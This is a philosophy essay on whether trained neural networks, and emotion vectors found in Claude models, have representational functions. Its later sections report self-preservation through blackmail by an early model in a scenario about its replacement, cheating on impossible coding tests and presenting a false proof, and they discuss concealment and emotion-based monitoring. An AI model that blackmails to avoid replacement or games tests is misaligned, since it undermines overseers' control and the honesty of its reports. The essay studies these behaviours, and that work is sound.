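This process looks much like selection. Taking one action means not taking another, so when heavy jobs lose value, resting replaces them. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau give a simplified example from the brain. Red things in a rat's new surroundings are edible and blue things are not. One connection between brain cells makes the rat eat red things, and another makes it eat blue things. Eating red things brings food, so the rat keeps the first connection and loses the second. They conclude that the surviving connection has acquired the function of causing feeding, and that its activity represents something edible. Their reasoning does not seem to require that the connections be made of living cells, although the official version of Garson's theory applies only to biological populations.

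Butlin argues that reinforcement learning gives a system goals, because the system learns to produce outputs for the sake of their later effects. An image classifier learns only to give the right label for each picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. He thinks classifying images is its function but not its goal. A classifier could contain an indicator of tigers, but on Scarantino's theory it could not fear them, because fear gives one goal priority over others and a classifier has no goals.

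### Gradient descent

Most neural networks, including many that learn from rewards, adjust their connections by gradient descent. The basic rule is

w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part influences the next. L is the loss, a score for how badly the network has done. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that controls the step size. The rule is to work out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, move it a little in that direction, and repeat.

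Suppose the robot's planner predicts how many minutes a job will lose to overheating by multiplying the temperature reading by a single weight, w. The weight starts at 0, so the reading has no influence at first. On a simplified scale, the reading is 2 and the job loses 6 minutes. If the training loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², it starts at 36, and its gradient, 4(2w − 6), starts at −24. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.2, then 1.92, then about 2.35, and eventually settles at 3, where the prediction is correct.

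The reading has gained control of the planning because it accompanied overheating. This closely resembles Dretske's example of a rat that learned to press a lever when a tone sounded. Butlin agrees that networks trained in this way meet Dretske's conditions, but he takes this to show that the conditions are too weak for agency.

### Is this selection?

Gradient descent works differently from natural selection, although it favours changes that improve a score. In evolution, a mutation occurs first and its effects determine whether it lasts, whereas gradient descent chooses each change by its expected effect. The robot's planner had one weight, and each new value replaced the last, so there was never a population of rival weights. The procedure calculated which direction would reduce the loss and moved the weight that way, without comparing several changes or checking the result. With a learning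 rate of 0.3, it would have moved the weight from 0 to 7.2 and kept the change even though the loss rose from 36 to about 71.

In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, Garson (2012) classes the strengthening of a connection as construction rather than selection, unless connections in a population compete to survive. The planner has only one weight, so it fails this test. A larger network may come closer. If a second sensor could predict overheating equally well, but the first already gave perfect predictions, there would be no error left to correct and the second sensor's weight would stay at 0. In this sense, connections can compete for influence. But a connection with a weight of 0 still exists, and later training may strengthen it, so it is unclear whether it has lost a competition to survive.

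Shea requires that feedback has shaped what the system is disposed to do, but he doesn't require a population. He also allows near misses to count, so gradient descent easily meets his requirement. Butlin follows Shea here and says that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones.

Garson has good reason to require competition, since it excludes things that merely keep themselves going, like the small rock in the stream. Gradient descent is different because it tends to change weights that make predictions worse. But a ball that rolls into a valley also moves downhill step by step and stays at the bottom, and its position has no function, so the mathematics alone can't give a trained weight its function.

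People set up a neural network's training to produce weights that do a job, so the weights can have what Millikan calls derived functions, which products get from the mechanisms that make them. Garson and Papineau already use derived functions for what an animal learns by simple association, since that kind of learning strengthens connections without regard to their effects. The training procedure has the function of producing weights that reduce the loss, so a trained weight can have the function of making planning depend on temperature, even if no engineer thought of temperature. Gradient descent probably isn't selection in the strict sense, but it can still give a state the function of indicating something.

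### What the training was for

Knowing that a state has the function of indicating something doesn't settle what it indicates. The robot's reading correlates with the temperature of the chip, but it may also correlate with heavy loads, hot afternoons and long shifts. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlations of this kind cannot fix what a network represents. They are responding to the proposal that large models develop similar inner structures because they are converging on the structure of reality. Even if the structures are similar, they argue, we still need to know what the network uses them for. They recommend Shea's approach, partly because theories that rely solely on evolution will be hard to apply to artificial systems.

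*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) works out what Shea's approach implies for language models. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word in existing text, and the loss depends only on which word comes next. Suppose Poland moved its capital but people went on writing as before. By this standard, "Warsaw" would still be the right answer for Poland's capital. In a later stage, many models learn from people's ratings of whether their answers are helpful and honest. By that standard, "Warsaw" would be wrong, so two models could give the same answer and only the one trained on ratings would be mistaken.

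The same difference could arise in the robot. If training rewarded the planner for predicting the next entry in its log, the reading's function would be to help predict entries, and a shutdown would be just another entry. If training rewarded it for avoiding shutdowns, the reading's function would be to indicate something that training selected against, and only this function resembles indicating danger.

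The claim about ratings faces a difficulty because raters reward answers that *seem* true to them. Training may therefore have favoured convincing answers, which are not always true. This is the same problem as that of the frog and the fly, but it is easier to solve for machines in one respect. Engineers can rerun the training with truth and persuasiveness separated, which nobody can do with the evolution of frogs.

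In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's theory to the lists of numbers that some programs use to encode words. He argues that these are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. If he is right, the numbers for "danger" are about the word's contexts, not about danger.

All of these proposals depend on some part of the system using the states in question. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics can't explain how representation begins, because a system must be organised to use its states before selection can give them content. In the robot, the weight started at 0, so training can explain how the planner came to use the reading, but not why there was a planner. The objection therefore has some force, but it doesn't show that the trained reading lacks content.

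### A lucky fault

Finally, suppose that neither people nor training connected the temperature sensor to the planner, and that the sensor was there only for the maintenance crew. Then a dropped crate damages the wiring and accidentally connects the two, and the robot starts putting off heavy jobs when its chip is hot.

On Cummins's theory, the reading functions as an indicator straight away, because it now helps explain how the robot avoids overheating. On an etiological theory, guiding the planner is not one of its functions, however well it does so. If the sensor sticks at 40 °C that afternoon and the chip burns out, the reading is false as a message to the maintenance crew, because the sensor was there to inform them. But the planner's use of the reading has not malfunctioned, because, like Swampman's first flight from a snake, it has no function to fail at.

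If the robot runs for a month first and the fault repeatedly saves it from burning out, Shea's account doesn't clearly settle whether the robot's reading has acquired a function. His definition allows survival to create functions only in organisms, yet his main illustration is a simple machine that acquires the function of reaching a charging point because doing so keeps it running. The robot's reading has acquired a function too if the illustration is right, but under the definition the robot would have to learn from the results, for example by strengthening the accidental connection when its jobs went well.

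The engineers might also notice that the damaged robot lasts longer than the others and build the same connection into the next model. In the new robots, the reading would have the function of guiding the planner from the day they left the factory, even though their wiring would be the same as the damaged robot's.

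## Emotion representations in language models

Nobody designed a part of a language model to deal with emotions, whereas an engineer chooses where to put a robot's temperature sensor. But in 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changes what the model does. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, they call the result "functional emotions" and add that it doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

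### How the researchers found them

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers had Claude write short stories in which a character felt a given emotion, such as "happy", "afraid" or "brooding". They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes how the researchers then turned 205,200 stories into "emotion vectors". The stories covered 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional dialogue. The resulting vector is a list of numbers that captures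 how activations for stories about that emotion differ from the rest.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for stories about fear and (3, 2) for all stories. The "afraid" vector would be the difference, (2, 0). To measure how strongly a passage activates the vector, researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the results, so a passage with activations (4, 7) scores 8 and one with (1, 7) scores 2. They can also "steer" the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it runs. Adding one and a half times the vector turns (1, 7) into (4, 7), so the later layers process the second passage as if it were the first.

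Similar emotions had similar vectors. The vectors varied most between unpleasant and pleasant emotions, and this variation had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of the words.

### What they respond to and what they change

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional language. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a life-threatening level, changing nothing else in the message, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The "surprised" vector rose sharply when a user asked Claude to review an attached contract but had attached nothing. The "desperate" vector became active late in a coding session, when Claude noted in its reasoning that it was running out of tokens (units of text).

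The vectors also predicted Claude's preferences. The researchers offered Claude pairs of activities from a set of 64, some appealing and some repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. Claude tended to choose the activity that more strongly activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while Claude read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

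In the best-known experiment, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22 percent of the time across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rates as 72 percent with more desperation and less calm, and 0 percent with the reverse, although Anthropic describes steering with each vector separately. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

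Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderately strengthening "angry" increased blackmail, but when it was strengthened a lot, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail.

The researchers also set programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Activation of the "desperate" representation rose after each failure, was highest when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Weakening the "calm" representation made cheating more common and produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating by about as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

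### What steering can show

Steering shows that later layers respond to these vectors, so the vectors have functions in Cummins's causal-role sense. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) uses "functional" in this sense, defining an emotion vector as functional if adding it changes behaviour.

The warehouse robot with the accidental wire would pass the same test, since raising its temperature reading by hand would make it put off heavy jobs. A steering experiment tests a finished model, which would respond the same way however its connections arose. The jump from 22 to 72 percent is therefore evidence of what "desperate" does now, but not of why training produced a state with that effect.

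Steering can also push a vector to strengths it may never reach by itself, so removing the vector is a better test of whether a model normally relies on it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* with two small Qwen models classifying tweets as positive or negative. They removed the part of the activations that lay along eight emotion vectors, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random parts that changed the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion vectors lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger one.

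On sentences from film reviews, the extra drop in performance was only about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models seem to make some use of this information, but it may only be about whether a text is positive or negative. Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism.

### Concepts of emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross suspect that Claude's emotion vectors are learned concepts of emotions that do not function as emotions, much as a novelist can describe terror without being terrified. One of their reasons is that the vectors are too consistent. They argue that the same emotion goes with different brain activity on different occasions, so a single fixed vector for fear looks more like the meaning of a word than an emotion.

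The "afraid" vector is not very convincing evidence that a language model represents fear in one consistent way, because it is an average over 1,200 stories. Averaging would produce a single vector even if the activations varied widely from story to story. Wager and colleagues similarly found a pattern for fear by combining brain studies that differed greatly.

Their other reason is better. Until the danger has passed, fear narrows people's attention, speeds up their decisions and affects what they remember. Goldenberg and Gross think that Claude's vectors change what the model writes without reorganising its processing, because every pass through the network has the same structure. Even with a fixed structure, the model can vary how much it draws on different parts of the earlier text, and the "afraid" vector might affect this. The experiments mostly measured Claude's output, so whether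 it does seems to be an open question. Goldenberg and Gross would accept sustained changes in attention, speed and choice of response as evidence of emotion, and they don't require a body or conscious feelings.

Anthropic's description of how long the states last gives some support to their view. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own when the story ends.

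However, a state can be an indicator without reorganising anything. Vasopressin, for example, guides the kidneys without narrowing attention. If Goldenberg and Gross are right, Claude's "afraid" vector could still be a selected indicator, but it would indicate *fear*, whereas fear itself is supposed to indicate danger. Similarly, someone who notices that a friend is frightened has a state that indicates fear, but may not be afraid.

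In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts that language models have a limited kind of functional emotion but denies that they have a lasting emotional character. Zare argues that character also requires internal conditions that affect whether the system can keep operating, a history that changes how it responds, and a model of itself that ties this history to stable values. For example, a language model can write a warm letter of thanks, but it will not usually feel bound to return the favour next month. Saving the conversation would not be enough, since the model might look up the favour even if the favour had not changed what it values.

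A system doesn't need character for its states to be indicators either, since salamanders can presumably detect predators without having stable values. But Zare's requirement that things can go well or badly for the system does matter, because otherwise no state could indicate danger *to the model*.

Zare, like Anthropic, treats consciousness as a separate question. This seems right, because we could know whether training selected the "desperate" state as an indicator or produced it as a by-product and still not know whether Claude feels anything.

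### Three hypotheses

There are at least three hypotheses about how training produced these states and their effects:

1. Training selected the states because they indicate the emotions of people and characters in text.
2. Training selected them because they indicate the model's own circumstances, such as being about to fail at a task.
3. Their effects on the model's conduct are by-products of learning to predict text.

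A state in a language model could be selected to indicate characters' emotions while its effect on blackmail is a by-product. "Selected" here means that training produced or kept something because of what it did, even if gradient descent isn't selection in the strictest sense.

### Learning to predict text

In pretraining, the model learns to predict how existing text continues. As Anthropic points out, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a state that marked the customer as angry would improve the model's predictions. It would do so only if it tended to occur when the customer was angry, and only because later layers used it to predict the next word. So for the hypothesis that these states indicate characters' emotions, the answer to all four questions is plausibly yes.

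If it is right, models other than Claude should have similar states, and they do. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pretrained, using new stories written by Claude. The main difference among the vectors again ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and it correlated with human ratings at 0.72. A second difference, between subdued and excited emotions, was less stable, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 between the main difference and pleasantness ratings in two smaller models. Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect behaviour.

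The method works less well on very small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) explains that small models with no later training can't reliably write a sad story when asked, so the method partly measures how well they write. Hollowell avoided this problem by having Claude write the stories.

This structure could exist without the model inferring how a character feels. Hollowell found much of it in the numbers Gemma assigns to each word before any layer processes the sentence. Words for similar emotions appear in similar contexts, which is enough to give them similar numbers. The Tylenol test is better evidence that a model uses more than word associations, because only the dose changed. However, that test was run on the finished Claude model.

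Hollowell also looked at which ordinary documents activated the vectors most. Many of the same passages activated sixteen fear-related vectors, which Hollowell describes as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector". If so, Gemma may recognise fear in text partly from descriptions of the body, much as Prinz thinks people recognise danger by sensing their own bodies.

It is also unclear whether pretraining makes the states about emotions or only about text. Suppose a character says "Great, another flat tyre", and the model's "happy" state becomes active. The state is mistaken if it indicates what the character feels, because the character is annoyed. But if it indicates that cheerful writing will follow, it is mistaken only if the next lines aren't cheerful. Pretraining rewards correct predictions of the text, so if the author went on to make the character delighted about the tyre, it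 would reward predicting that, however unconvincing the writing was. In most writing, characters' feelings match the text that follows, so training may not determine which the state represents.

On either reading the state could be wrong, because a state that represents *someone else* as afraid is mistaken if that person is calm. Zare holds that an emotion representation has nothing to be correct about and can only be appropriate or inappropriate. That may be true of fear itself, though Prinz would disagree.

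It is hard to see how pretraining could have selected states for indicating the model's own circumstances. The text already existed, so the model's predictions did not affect what came next, and dangers in a story did not threaten the model.

The effects on conduct, however, could easily have begun as effects on predictions. Desperate people in novels and news reports often make threats or cheat, so a link between desperation and threats would help a model predict what they do. The same link could produce blackmail when the model writes Alex's emails. Blackmail would then be a by-product, because pretraining preserved the link for its use in predicting characters, not for anything it did for an assistant. Zare takes this possibility seriously and points out that steering can't rule it out, because a concept that a model uses to predict text will also influence the text it produces.

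### Learning from ratings and rewards

Later training scores what the model writes, so the model's own situation can begin to matter. According to Anthropic, this training made the vectors for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude and those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the pretrained and finished versions of Claude using the same vectors. Hollowell reports that the patterns of activity in the two versions had a correlation of 0.83 in neutral scenarios and 0.67 in challenging ones. The changes between versions were very similar in both kinds of scenario, with a correlation of 0.90. That looks more like a change in the assistant's usual tone than a new ability to detect its circumstances, although such a broad comparison might miss a new ability.

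The best evidence that the states track the model's own circumstances is that the "desperate" vector rises when tests keep failing or tokens are running out, both of which really happen to the model. But it also rose in the blackmail scenario, when the phrase "only 7 minutes remain" appeared in the model's reasoning about Alex's replacement, though nobody was about to replace Claude. This was a false alarm if the state indicates the model's own circumstances, but accurate about Alex if it indicates characters' emotions. The same vector had become active earlier, when the model read the executive's desperate emails about keeping the affair quiet. In the Tylenol case, too, the danger was to the user, not the model.

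The simplest explanation is that the assistant is one more character whose emotions the model keeps track of. The states could still indicate the model's own circumstances, since a convincing fiction could falsely trigger such an indicator. Zare suggests testing this by comparing a budget that actually runs out with one that is only described as running out. The most informative case would be a real shortage that the text never mentions, provided the model could detect it some other way, such as from the length of the conversation.

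Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may track features of situations that people tend to describe in emotional language, such as having few options left, rather than emotions. Peiris draws on Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove something that can't be proved. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and activation of the "satisfied" vector rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction odd here because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

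Another of the report's findings is more helpful to Peiris. Pleasant emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely, while unpleasant ones made them less likely, as did a vector for perfectionism, which is a personality trait. Perhaps unpleasant emotions and perfectionism both put the model into the kind of situation where people take care. They could also have the same effect for different reasons, since nervous people and conscientious people both tend to check their work.

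Peiris would like Anthropic to examine episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, and see whether the emotion vectors stay flat while other internal features associated with concealment are active. If they do, that would show that monitoring emotions can miss some misconduct, but not what the vectors indicate when they are active. Anthropic could test that with stories in which a character's emotion doesn't match the situation, such as a condemned man who is at peace and a frantic gambler who has plenty of options. If the "desperate" vector is more active for the gambler, it tracks the emotion, and if it is more active for the condemned man, it tracks the lack of options.

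### Testing for selection

Later training could have turned a by-product into a selected effect. The released Claude rarely resorts to blackmail, which suggests that later training did not favour it. But training could have favoured cheating on programming tasks, because a cheat that passes the tests may earn a reward.

Suppose a model cheats on 60 percent of impossible tasks during training, but on only 20 percent when researchers block the influence of its "desperate" representation. If each cheat earns one point, that influence adds an average of 0.4 points per impossible task, and training will tend to strengthen it.

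This would make cheating a selected effect of "desperate" without making "desperate" an indicator of impossible tasks. If training rewarded cheating as much on tasks that the model could have solved honestly, it would not matter whether "desperate" occurred with impossible tasks, just as a horse's teeth are useful whatever its age. If training rewarded honest solutions more than cheating whenever they were available, the influence of "desperate" would increase reward only because the state tended to occur when no honest solution was available. "Desperate" would then be a good candidate for a selected indicator of the model's own circumstances.

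Researchers could look for selection by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. If the "desperate" vector's influence on cheating grew only after cheating began to earn rewards, that would suggest selection. Hollowell proposes a simpler comparison between the pretrained Gemma and the version Google later trained as an assistant, to see how much the vectors themselves changed.

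Timing alone can't distinguish a selected effect from a by-product, because both can appear together, as when a heart starts pumping blood and making sound at the same time. A more informative test would train a model twice from the same checkpoint, rewarding cheating in only one run. If the "desperate" representation's influence on cheating grew only in that run, the rewards were probably responsible. Blocking that influence during some of the training would then show whether it had helped the model earn those rewards.

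Some results hint that training after pretraining gives existing states new uses. Hollowell reports that Han and colleagues derived a direction in a model's activations from rewards and found that it aligned closely with the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The direction was already partly present in models that had only been pretrained, so later training seems to have put it to a new use, somewhat as selection adapted penguins' wings for swimming. But this doesn't show that the state's effects led to the rewards, because a state that merely accompanied rewarded behaviour would align with reward just as well.

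It is also unclear whether training selected for distress in Gemma or produced it as a by-product. Hollowell cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that pretrained versions of Gemma and two other models were about equally prone to distress, but that Gemma became more prone to it after later training. Perhaps raters preferred answers that expressed distress, or perhaps they preferred something else that came with it, such as a more personal style. Researchers could test whether the two can be separated by rewarding the style while penalising the distress. To find out which one the original training favoured, they would need to know how the raters scored answers that had only one of them.
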